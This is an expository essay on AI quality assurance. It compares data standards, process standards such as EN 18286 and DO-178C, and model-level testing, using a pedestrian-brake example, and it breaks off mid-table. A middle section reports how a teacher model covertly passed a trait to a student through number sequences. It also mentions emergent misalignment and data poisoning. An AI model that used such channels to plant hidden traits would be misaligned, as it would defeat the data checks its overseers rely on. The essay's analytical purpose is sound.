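# Where Quality Assurance for AI Should Sit: Data and Software Standards, Analysis of Individual Models, or Both

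## What quality assurance means and where it can be applied to AI

Quality assurance is planned activity meant to justify confidence that a product meets stated requirements. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's survey of accepted knowledge in software engineering, divides it into product assurance, in which engineers examine what they have built, and process assurance, in which they examine how they built it. AI complicates both because an AI product usually contains a model that a computer derived from data and no programmer wrote. Anyone who wants to assure the product's quality has to decide whether to check the data, the developer's software and working methods, the finished model, or the whole product in use. These checks differ in cost and support different conclusions.

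### Quality assurance for ordinary software

A requirement states what a product must do, or how well it must do it. Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) uses the example of a function that takes a date and returns the next day's date. The specification, which is the requirements written out in detail, names the Gregorian calendar, which determines the right answer for every valid input. A programmer writes rules that produce those answers, including the leap-year rule, and a tester can enter 28 February 2020 and expect 29 February. A single wrong date is a bug, even if the function gets 99% of dates right.

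Verification checks a product against its specification, but not whether the specification describes the right product. If the customer needed the Hebrew calendar, the function passes every test and is still useless to them. Validation would reveal this problem because it compares the product with the purpose it has to serve. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with the usual way of remembering the difference: the question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?" In NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of its systems engineering handbook, verification means gathering evidence for every "shall" statement in the requirements document. Validation means trying the product in its intended environment, where possible with the people who will operate it.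 The chapter warns that some systems pass verification and then fail validation, at a stage when redesign is expensive.

*Quality Assurance Basics*, another chapter of Kästner's book, sorts the ways of carrying out these checks into three groups. Dynamic methods, most commonly testing, run the software. Static methods analyse code and documents without running anything; they include code review and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program matches its specification. Process evaluation looks at the team's habits, for instance whether it documents its requirements and tracks known defects. Testing samples a few of infinitely many possible runs, so it can find defects but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification takes so much work that teams reserve it for small, critical pieces of code. A disciplined process prevents some sloppy mistakes but does not guarantee good software.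 The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* accordingly treats testing as necessary but, in most cases, not enough to establish that software fits its intended use.

The combination works fairly well for ordinary software because every check refers to the same written rules. A reviewer can read the leap-year rule in the code, a tester can try it, and an auditor can look up who approved it. A trained model lacks most of these written rules.

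### Where a model's behaviour comes from

Suppose a manufacturer builds a car brake that engages automatically when a pedestrian is in the car's path. A camera feeds images to a model, the model detects whether a pedestrian is there, and a controller applies the brake. In this invented example, the brake must miss no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrian encounters, and 2% of encounters happen at night in rain.

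Nobody knows how to write rules that pick out a pedestrian from the brightness values of a million pixels. So the developer collects images, pays people to mark the pedestrians in them, and writes a training program. The program starts with a large set of roughly random numbers, called weights. It uses them to compute a prediction for an image, compares the prediction with the human label, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection, and the result is the model. *Wasted large language models* (2026) describes this output as low-level instructions for multiplying and adding numbers in a very specific way, rather than code that a person could read, and recalls that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy named such programs "Software 2.0" in 2017.

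The code that runs the finished model can be short, and much the same code could run a tumour-detection model with different weights. A reviewer who reads every line will learn how the model does its arithmetic, but not whether the brake detects a person under an umbrella. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), an early review of the field, says that systems with learned components may lack complete specifications, "or even source code", for some of their critical behaviour.

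Examining a model's code can also be informative. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026) examined models that estimate how power stations should run to meet demand at low cost. They rewrote the description of a grid in thirteen ways that leave the electrical problem unchanged, such as renumbering its junctions, and checked whether the answers stayed the same. For two published models, they ran the tests once with the trained weights and once with random ones. The summary verdicts were the same for both sets of weights on all thirteen tests, which points to causes in the design. In one of the models, inspecting the source code and running further experiments led them to an indexing bug. Yet the size of the discrepancies depended heavily on training. In that model, they were larger with the trained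 weights in 55 of 60 comparisons, by a median factor of 7.5. Consistency under renumbering is also a favourable case for inspecting code, because a designer can build it in. The ability to recognise pedestrians, by contrast, exists only in the trained weights, so it can't be tested in a network with random ones.

Without a specification, a test result means something different. Felderer and Ramler (2021) point out in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* that a system with 99% accuracy will fail in about one run out of a hundred, which conventional testing would record as a long list of defects and machine-learning engineers accept as normal. Kästner argues in *Machine Learning in Production* that evaluating a model is always validation rather than verification, because there is no written specification to verify it against. That seems right for single outputs but too strong for the brake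 as a whole, because the limit of 1 in 1,000 is a written requirement that a tester can check by counting misses over enough representative encounters.

It is harder to tell whether the limit is the right one. It permits 100 misses in 100,000 encounters. Of those encounters, 2,000 happen at night in rain, and all 100 misses could be among them. The brake would then meet its requirement while failing to detect one pedestrian in twenty on rainy nights. It could also meet the requirement by braking all the time, because it would never miss a pedestrian. Kästner gives the opposite example from cancer screening, where one patient in 2,000 has the disease and a program that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9% of the time but finds no cases. Testing against the original limit would not reveal that the manufacturer also needs a limit on false alarms and, very probably, a separate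 limit for rainy nights.

### Four places to check

Felderer and Ramler gave one of the first systematic accounts of where quality assurance can be applied to AI. Writing as software engineers, they described AI-based systems along three dimensions. The first is the type of artefact, which can be the data, the model, the framework (the software library that supplies the learning algorithms) or the system. The second is the process, which ranges from developing components in isolation to revising them continuously with feedback from use. The third is the qualities that matter, such as correctness, robustness and fairness. The scheme is useful mainly because it distinguishes the things being checked. The word "testing" also needed clarifying, because software engineers used it to mean running a system to expose defects, while machine-learning researchers used it to mean measuring a trained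 model on data held back from training.

To decide where assurance should sit, it helps to change the map by combining the framework with the process, because both exist independently of any particular model. A manufacturer will use much the same libraries, training code and review meetings for this year's brake and next year's. This leaves four levels, each with its own kind of object.

| Level | Object of the check | A question about the brake |
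|---|---|---|
| Data | A dataset | Do the training images include wet nights, with correct labels? |
| Software and process | An organisation, with its code and working methods | Does the manufacturer review its training code and record each change? |
| Model | One trained artefact | How many pedestrians in the test images does this set of weights miss? |
| System | The artefact in use, with the software, hardware and people around it | Does the car stop in time when the camera lens is wet? |

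Data comes first in production, and its faults carry into later stages. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, describing work on data validation by Breck and colleagues, stresses that errors in the data can damage a model whichever learning algorithm the developer uses. If the people who labelled the brake's training images overlooked pedestrians in dark clothing, a better algorithm will reproduce that error more closely.

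Faults in the software can be hard to notice because a model can perform respectably despite them. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) argues that a model's results, good or bad, don't establish whether its training program is sound. All models make some errors, so a wrong prediction need not come from a bug. A high score is also weak evidence of correct code, since nobody knows what score a correct program would have reached. If the brake misses 1 pedestrian in 1,200, it meets the requirement, but it might have missed only 1 in 5,000 without a bug in the training code.

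At the model level, an examiner can test the learned behaviour directly. A test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is correct, and some measure of coverage, which is the share of relevant conditions that the tests exercise. It also needs access, and Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights and intermediate calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, documents, data and the developer's own test results. An outsider with black-box access can thus test a model without learning anything reliable about the data or process behind it.

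However, a model is only one component of a system. Owotogbe and colleagues observe that failures can arise from the interaction of several components, so it is uncertain whether testing the model alone is sufficient. For example, the brake's model may recognise a pedestrian correctly, but the controller may react half a second late. A system can also be safer than its model if, for instance, a radar sensor detects a person whom the camera model missed.

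Practitioners report trouble at most of these levels. In *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 50 interview and survey studies with more than 4,758 participants in total. Nineteen of the studies reported that models are hard to test for lack of specifications, and 17 reported difficulty with data quality. Eight reported that teams find it hard to test pipelines and whole systems and often neglect to. The lower last figure doesn't show that the problem is rare, because many of the 50 studies had a narrower subject and may never have asked about it. Some practitioners also described systems that failed even though the model had given the correct result. The studies date from 2022 or earlier, before general-purpose language models became common in software.

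The maker of the brake can describe its operating domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work, in terms of roads, speeds and weather, but the developer of such a language model, which produces text in reply to any text, cannot list its uses in advance. The same model may draft a contract, debug a program and answer a question about medication. *Machine Learning in Production* notes that such models learn from so much text that it is hard to imagine what would count as unfamiliar input. This makes quality assurance harder at every level. A limit of 1 failure in 1,000 has no clear meaning unless someone defines what the 1,000 are, and a dataset can hardly represent conditions of use that nobody knows. At the system level, the developer may not even see the product that needs checking, since other companies build the products in which the model runs.

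### Three answers

With a limited budget, assurance has to focus on some of the four levels more than others. One option is to set rules for data and software and rely on developers to follow them. The main advantage is that a rule written once covers every model an organisation makes. It can also prevent faults before a model is released, and an inspector can apply it without interpreting the model's weights.

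The opposite approach is to analyse every model. A pedestrian encounters a vehicle controlled by one particular set of weights, whatever the quality of the records behind it. Only testing those weights or studying their internal workings provides direct evidence of how they behave. This approach is most appealing where two models trained in the same way can turn out differently.

Other proposals fall between these. They set a common method of evaluation, or combine evidence from several levels, but let developers choose how to build. Their appeal is that one kind of evidence can make up for what another cannot show. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sketches how an outside team might do this. The team rates five stages of a system's life, from formulating the problem to monitoring after release. It judges the process at each stage by interviewing staff, and the outputs by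 examining documents and other artefacts. For the most capable general-purpose models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit lasting a few weeks, in which auditors test several versions of a model and see limited non-public company information. In more demanding audits, they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and examine the model's internals for behaviour that could distort the results.

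Combining standards with analysis of individual models raises the problem of how to weigh different kinds of evidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* provides for an overall rating as well as ratings for each stage, which requires deciding how much a strength in one place may offset a weakness in another. If the brake's manufacturer keeps exemplary records but its model misses one pedestrian in twenty on wet nights, an average of the two ratings would be worthless. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, are one attempt to make that weighing explicit.

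## Data standards: what checking a dataset can and cannot show

A data standard sets requirements for the datasets that developers use to train or test models. An inspector applying one to the brake would check where the images came from (provenance), whether people marked the pedestrians correctly, whether images or labels are missing (completeness), and whether the images bear on the brake's task (relevance). The images as a whole should also resemble the conditions in which the car will drive (representativeness). The test images should be separate from the training images, since a model can do well on images it was trained on without having learned to detect pedestrians. An inspector can check nearly all of this before any model exists.

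### What the standards ask for

The ISO/IEC 5259 series, written by the two main international standards bodies, is the fullest international treatment of data quality for AI. The final draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), lists 23 characteristics of data, including accuracy, balance and representativeness, and gives ways to measure them. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), reproduces the published text without changes.

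Under the series, each organisation selects the data characteristics that matter for its task and sets its own acceptance criteria. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), a paper on collecting data from vehicles, quotes the underlying definition, under which data have quality when they fulfil "the organization's data requirements for a specific context". A manufacturer could therefore conform while setting very low requirements for its night images, and a certificate would mean little to anyone who had not seen those requirements.

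Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used in high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, quotes most of the text. Data for training, validation (comparing candidate models during development) and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible in view of the system's purpose. Developers must also attend to the data's origin, labelling, likely biases and gaps, and to the setting in which people will use the system. According to *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026), engineers usually take completeness to mean that no record has gaps, but the Act extends it to the coverage of populations. For example, if every image in a dataset has a label but none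 shows a rainy night, the dataset is complete only in the engineers' sense.

The Act gives no number for "sufficiently". A draft European standard on the quality and governance of datasets, prEN 18284, is partly meant to fill that gap. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it will define metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. If the Commission accepts it as a harmonised standard and publishes it in the EU's Official Journal, developers who follow it will be legally presumed to comply. Davenport, who convenes the group drafting it, outlined a version from June 2025 with separate chapters on raw data, on annotations (the labels that people add) and on maintaining a dataset after release. The group left out one paragraph of Article 10, on using sensitive personal data to detect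 bias, partly because nobody knew how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

The draft is late. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development in July 2026, although the ISO/IEC series and EN 18286, a quality management standard, had already been published. Its final stage may be quick, because the European bodies responsible will skip the formal vote on certain AI standards if the public enquiry goes well. CMS, a law firm, includes the drafts on datasets and bias among these standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version, so the first edition could appear with known objections unresolved.

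The European draft is still needed even though the ISO/IEC series is finished. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's research centre, criticises international standards because they tend to protect the objectives of organisations, whereas the Act protects individuals. The brief calls for data measures that respond to the risks individuals face. For example, a manufacturer may reasonably conclude that rainy nights are too rare to justify the cost of filming them, but pedestrians would set the requirement differently.

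### Turning a quality into a number

Most measures in the ISO/IEC series are ratios. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as X = A/B, where B is the number of elements to which a requirement applies and A is the number that meet it. For a table with N records and M required fields, completeness is the number of filled cells divided by N × M. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from the European standards organisation ETSI, gives the example of a pump log with five records, five fields and three empty cells, which scores 22/25, or 88%.

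Even this requires deciding what counts as a gap. In a census dataset that ETSI also scored, a question mark stands for a missing answer. A program that looked only for empty cells would report no gaps, even though 4,262 of the 455,854 cells lack a value.

ETSI's measure of label quality has the same form:

label quality = correct labels ÷ labels assessed

Its example uses ten labels from driving images, which an auditor compares with labels that experts have checked. A label passes if it names the right kind of object and the overlap between its box and the expert-checked box is at least 90% of the total area the two boxes cover. Seven labels pass, so the score is 70%. The three failures are a car labelled as a truck, a truck labelled as a bus, and a slightly loose box around a pedestrian. None of these errors would affect the brake much. The dangerous error is a pedestrian whom nobody labelled,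 which this check misses because there is no label to assess. A dataset that scores 100% could therefore be worse for the brake than this one, unless the auditors also search whole images for people the labellers overlooked.

Jung and colleagues point out that the standards also don't specify how to decide whether a value is correct. They wrote software that supplies the missing steps, mostly by learning the expected values from a clean sample, and tested it by adding errors to a table of hospital data. When they put typing errors into half the values of the affected columns, the score for syntactic accuracy (whether a value is permissible) fell by 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they swapped values within a column at the same rate, it fell by 0.004, because the swapped values were all permissible. The swaps lowered another measure, which used a language model to judge each value in context,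 by 0.57. One of the other standard measures improved as typing errors accumulated, because values that occur only once raise its score. The brake's labels have the same problem. "Pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" are both valid entries, so a check of permissible values will accept either one for any image.

Representativeness cannot be checked automatically. Jung and colleagues class the ISO/IEC ratio for it among the measures that need expert judgement. ETSI's formula for "representation bias" divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's. In its example, a program that screens job applicants selects 56 of 100 people from one group and 80 of 100 from the other, which gives 0.70, below a common warning level of 0.8. This counts as representation bias even though the two groups are equally large. The formula may well detect unfair treatment, but it would not detect that a dataset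 has too few examples of a condition such as rainy nights.

### A test that inherits the dataset's gap

For the brake, comparing shares is enough, provided that somebody knows the real ones. Suppose that night rain, which makes up 2% of real encounters, accounts for only 0.5% of the manufacturer's dataset, and that the brake misses 10% of pedestrians in night rain and 0.01% in all other conditions. The manufacturer sets aside a random part of the dataset for testing, so night rain makes up 0.5% of the test as well. The overall miss rate is the rate in each condition multiplied by that condition's share:

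- In the test: 0.005 × 10% + 0.995 × 0.01% = 0.05% + 0.00995% ≈ 0.06%
- On the road: 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.01% = 0.2% + 0.0098% ≈ 0.21%

| Per 100,000 encounters | In the test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters in night rain | 500 | 2,000 |
| Misses in night rain | 50 | 200 |
| Misses in other conditions | about 10 | about 10 |
| All misses | about 60 | about 210 |
| Misses the requirement permits | 100 | 100 |

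The brake passes its test comfortably but in use misses about twice as many pedestrians as its requirement permits. This could happen even if every image in the test were sharp and every label correct. A larger test would not help if the manufacturer drew it from the same collection.

A data check could catch the problem before anyone ran the test, by comparing the dataset's 0.5% with the real share of 2%. The check would need a record of the weather and time of day for each image, and an estimate of the real share from a source other than the dataset. It would also need the right measure. ETSI defines coverage as the share of required categories that appear in the data, so the dataset scores 100% because it contains some rainy nights. The ISO/IEC series has a measure that compares whole distributions. With one common choice of distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between shares),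 the two distributions are 0.015 apart, which would be a score of 0.985 under Jung and colleagues' convention. Of these measures, only the ratio of the two shares, 0.5/2 = 0.25, makes the shortage obvious.

Once it has found the gap, the manufacturer can correct the test result without new images, if the test contains enough rainy nights to estimate the miss rate there. It calculates the miss rate for each condition and weights the rates by the conditions' real shares, which gives 0.21%. Repairing the brake is harder, because raising night rain to 2% of the training images may still leave too few examples to learn from. The manufacturer might do better to raise it to 20%, which would make the training data less representative but probably make the brake safer. Article 10 seems to leave room for this, since it requires data to be sufficiently representative for a purpose. An inspector who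 applied one fixed ratio to both training and test data would penalise the manufacturer for this choice.

The test result also depends on keeping the training and test sets separate. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) suggests that the overlap should be as low as possible, "such as less than 10%". That limit would be far too loose for the brake. If the brake's true miss rate were 0.11% and it never missed a pedestrian in images it had trained on, a 10% overlap would lower the measured rate to 0.099%, and the brake would pass.

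Removing identical files does not make the remaining examples independent. Two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different files that show the same person in the same coat. Davenport's outline of prEN 18284 calls for the "semantic independence" of test data, which suggests that independence should be judged by what the images show. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) also recommends independent examples drawn from the same distribution, and warns that test results may otherwise be over-optimistic.

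### Whether good data ensures a good model

A stronger claim is that data which pass every check will produce a good model. Jung and colleagues found that their quality scores fell together with a model's performance, but they trained the model on undamaged data and damaged only the evaluation data. Their result shows that a model does worse when its inputs are corrupt. It does not show how far clean training data guarantees a good model.

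Subliminal learning is a direct counterexample. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything besides numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned (further trained) an existing "student" model on these examples, without showing it the instruction about the animal. Finally, they gave the student 50 differently worded prompts, 100 times each, and counted how often its answers named the animal.

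With wolves as the trait, the rate rose from a baseline of 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the student's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and reached 97.9% under a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. An inspector would have found nothing wrong with the training data, because the records were complete, correctly formatted and relevant to the task of continuing a sequence.

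The effect is fragile, though, and Nief and colleagues attribute it to a particular training method. LoRA leaves a model's original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two thin matrices, α scales the correction, and the rank r limits how complex the correction can be. With the default prompt, the student named wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Training all the weights made the effect disappear. The effect also depended on the system prompt: the student that reached 97.9% under the ChatGPT prompt fell to 13.0% with no system prompt, and to 0.9% under one that introduced it as Qwen, its real name. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at all, and neither did preferences in Llama 3.1, another family of models.

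It is less clear that LoRA explains every case. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. A fondness for wolves is also very different from a safety failure, so these experiments show that unwanted traits can spread this way but provide little evidence of how often harmful ones do.

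This fragility reduces the practical danger, but it strengthens the case against relying on data checks, because neither the rank nor the system prompt is a property of the dataset. Number sequences from the same teacher can produce a student that hardly ever mentions wolves or one that mentions them half the time, and nobody could predict which by inspecting the numbers alone.

Visible content can also have unexpectedly wide effects. Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in 2025, which Nief and colleagues summarise as narrow fine-tuning that produces broadly misaligned models. These models behave in ways people did not intend, well beyond the task in the training data. Under Article 10, data must be relevant in view of the intended purpose, so a dataset might meet that requirement and still cause damage in other uses. The problem hardly arises for the brake, which has only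 one use, but it is more serious for a company that adapts a language model to a single task and then lets customers ask it anything.

Interference can also be deliberate, as in data poisoning, where someone plants examples in a training set to change how the model behaves. The outline of prEN 18284 has clauses on poisoned data and poisoned annotations.

### Whether better data rules would help

A defender of data standards can reply that subliminal learning exposes a gap that better rules could close. The numbers looked harmless because nobody checked what had generated them. A provenance record that named the teacher model and included its instructions would have shown that the numbers came from a model told to love wolves. Article 10 already covers the origin of data, and such records are easy to keep when developers generate their own data.

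The reply holds for this experiment, because the experimenters chose the trait and could have recorded it. But a teacher might have picked up a trait that nobody had noticed. The record would then show only which teacher produced the data, and someone would have to examine that teacher to find out whether its output was safe to train on. So a sensible data rule, such as "do not train on the output of a model that nobody has assessed", depends on analyzing individual models.

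Scoring the records does not solve this problem. ETSI's lineage score is the percentage of critical data elements that have a complete documented history. The score does not depend on what the records reveal, so a fully documented dataset from the wolf-loving teacher would score 100%.

A more technical filter may work better. Nief and colleagues cite a study by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to places in the data where teacher and student would have predicted different tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). Masking those tokens during training removed the effect. This check can't be done with the data alone, because it requires running both models. Provenance records are worth requiring for the problems they catch, but the student still needs to be tested.

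### Data that nobody can read

The largest language models learn from so much web text that no team could inspect every document. Inspectors can check a random sample, but this only gives them an upper limit on how common faults are likely to be. If they read 3,000 documents and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are faulty (the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). In a collection of 10 billion documents, up to about 10 million could still be faulty.

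Automated checks can cover a whole dataset, but they raise false alarms. The language model that Jung and colleagues used to check values gave their undamaged table an average score of 0.983, so it flagged nearly 2% of the values, some of which may have been real errors. At a similar rate, it would flag well over 100 million of the 10 billion documents, which would also be too many for people to review.

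Checking representativeness raises a different problem because it requires a target population, which the ISO/IEC series defines as the one "to which inferences are to be made". The brake's target population is its future encounters with pedestrians. A general-purpose model has no such population, because nobody can list its uses in advance, so there is no population figure like the brake's 2% to compare with the 0.5% in the dataset.

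EU law accordingly requires less of these models' developers. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, they must publish a summary of the training content, using a six-page template that covers the sources of the data and some aspects of its processing. The summary is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search had found five of these summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. The paper also introduces 242 metrics for judging whether a summary is clear, complete and usable. Because the metrics assess the summary and not the data, a summary could do well on all of them and still describe a poor dataset.

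For web-scale training data, a data standard can consist of rules about which sources a developer admits, how it filters the data and removes duplicates, and what records it keeps. An auditor can check whether the developer followed these rules, but this provides more evidence about the developer's process than about the data itself.

Stricter requirements remain feasible for test data. For high-risk systems developed without training, Article 10 already applies its quality criteria only to the test data. A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model is in a similar position in practice, since it cannot inspect the model's training data but can assemble its own test. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) proposes questions for such a company, including whether the test applications reflect the countries and qualification systems where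 employers will use the tool, and whether they allow for candidates who write their applications with AI. Much still depends on the developer's technical choices, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes about measuring accuracy under the Act. But people can read a few thousand applications individually and correct errors before anyone relies on the score.

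## Software and process standards: what a certified way of working shows

A process standard specifies how an organisation must develop, document and maintain its systems. An inspector applying one to the brake's manufacturer would check who approved the requirements, whether engineers reviewed the training code, and what the company does when a driver reports a near miss.

Europe's main example is EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard for providers of high-risk AI. A provider is the company or public body that develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and releases it under its own name. CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the EU's Official Journal cited it. The standard changes what providers need to document, but a provider could follow it closely and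 still release a poor model.

### What EN 18286 requires

*prEN 18286* (2025), CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of the standard, defines "quality" narrowly as fulfilling regulatory requirements, mainly those of the AI Act. In general quality management, the term includes what customers expect.

Under the draft, senior managers must adopt a quality policy, provide the necessary resources and assign responsibility for each part of the work. The provider then divides the system's life into stages, from design and data handling to support after release, and writes procedures for them. It must also translate the law into complete, unambiguous and checkable requirements for the particular system. For the brake, the provider could write "misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians" but not "detects pedestrians reliably", because nobody could tell whether the brake met the second requirement.

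The draft does require tests of the finished system. The provider must write test plans that include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and it must describe the test conditions so that the tests are reproducible. It must also validate the system before release and decide how often to repeat the validation. But the provider chooses the limits, so a provider that accepts 1 miss in 100 could have as orderly a test plan as one that accepts 1 in 1,000.

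After release, the provider monitors the system, controls changes to it and reports serious incidents. The draft allows 10 days for reporting a death, 2 days for incidents involving critical infrastructure and 15 days for other serious incidents. The provider also has to find the cause of any problem and check whether similar faults exist elsewhere.

Some of the most useful provisions are optional. The draft requires ("shall") that a provider be able to identify each version of a system and trace it to the businesses that received it. It only recommends ("should") linking that version to the specific models and datasets inside. This link is essential for a learned system, since two versions of the brake might differ only in their weights.

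### What "presumption of conformity" means

Providers that follow EN 18286 are now legally presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that it covers. A national authority can rebut this presumption, but it has to show that the system breaks the law. The standard is voluntary, and a provider that prefers its own methods has to justify them itself.

How far the presumption extends depends on Annex ZA, a table at the back of the standard that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. The October 2025 draft covers these provisions:

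- all thirteen points of Article 17(1), which requires a quality management system
- Article 72, on monitoring after release
- the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation.

The draft table explicitly leaves out Article 17(2), on adapting the quality management system to the provider's size. It also makes the point about risk management conditional on the provider's risk management complying with Article 9. The table in the published edition is not identical, so providers need to check that one.

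The larger omissions are Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15, which deal with risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to have a proper quality management system, but not an accurate product. BSI, the British standards body, advertises the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", which is far too broad. Separate standards, including prEN 18284 for datasets, are meant to cover most of the other articles.

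The presumption can also apply without any outside inspection. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the providers of most high-risk systems can verify their own quality management. Independent assessors, known as notified bodies, do this for certain biometric systems. A statement that a company "complies with EN 18286" may therefore rest on an independent audit or only on the company's own review.

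The obligations do not apply yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the standards and the national authorities were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new rules unless its design changes significantly.

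The brake falls largely outside this regime. EU vehicle law appears in Section B of Annex I, and under the amended Article 2(2) only a few provisions of the Act apply directly to products in that section. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the sector's own laws should eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. That would bring in the data rules of Article 10, but not Article 17. The brake's manufacturer could still adopt EN 18286 voluntarily to organise its work.

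### Two international standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known alternative. It specifies a management system for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and independent firms certify organisations against it. The organisation assesses its own risks, compares its safeguards with a list in an annex, and justifies any listed safeguard it omits.

That freedom is one reason the EU needed a different standard. According to Adam Leon Smith, the Commission's AI Office said in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act. He adds that a harmonised standard must not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which safeguards to choose from a list. Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of their work, because the European draft includes a table matching the two standards. But the draft still lets providers choose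 their own test limits, which may matter more to a pedestrian's safety than the choice of safeguards.

ISO/IEC 25059, also from 2023, provides a quality model for products: an organised list of characteristics that a developer can specify and measure. It extends an older model for ordinary software by adding characteristics such as robustness, user controllability and intervenability (the degree to which an operator can step in to prevent harm). The standard also accounts for learned systems sometimes being wrong, so developers have to measure how often they are correct.

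For the brake, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that the manufacturer has a system for managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 25059 would prompt its testers to examine robustness as well as accuracy. Neither standard sets a maximum number of missed pedestrians, so the manufacturer could use both and still have no defensible limit on misses.

### The argument for process assurance

The argument for process assurance, which examines how a product's maker works, starts from the premise that some required failure rates are too low to verify by testing the product. In civil aviation, a failure that could destroy a large airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for more than 100,000 years to reach that total.

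This premise is strong for aircraft but weak for the brake as specified, because a limit of 1 in 1,000 can be checked reasonably well with several thousand representative encounters. It would become relevant if the manufacturer wanted to claim a far lower rate, or if the failure were one that should never happen.

The argument also depends on disciplined development reducing defects. There is good reason to expect this, since an independent reviewer may notice an error the programmer overlooked, and a team that records every change can find out which one caused a fault. Airliner makers develop software under strict process rules, and airliners have an excellent safety record. But aviation also has redundant equipment, trained pilots and thorough accident investigations, so it is hard to say how much of that record is due to software discipline.

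A process that carefully checks code against requirements offers little protection if the requirements themselves are dangerous, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. In two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The software was doing what its specification called for.

For AI, the argument also assumes that checks designed for written code will work for behaviour learned from data. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, and aviation's own software standard shows why.

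### How DO-178C measures coverage

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for airborne software. It assigns software a level according to the worst effect a failure could have, and higher levels carry more objectives. Level A, the highest, has 71 objectives, which cover planning, requirements, design, coding, testing and change control. Some require a check by someone other than the developer. DO-178C does not translate a level into a software failure rate.

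Some of the objectives concern code coverage, the share of the program that the tests exercise:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of every condition |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No code-coverage requirement |

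A decision is an expression that comes out true or false, and conditions are the simple parts it consists of. Suppose the brake's controller contains this rule: apply the brake if a pedestrian is detected AND the car is moving, OR if the driver presses the pedal. Four tests are enough for Level A:

| Test | Pedestrian detected | Car moving | Pedal pressed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
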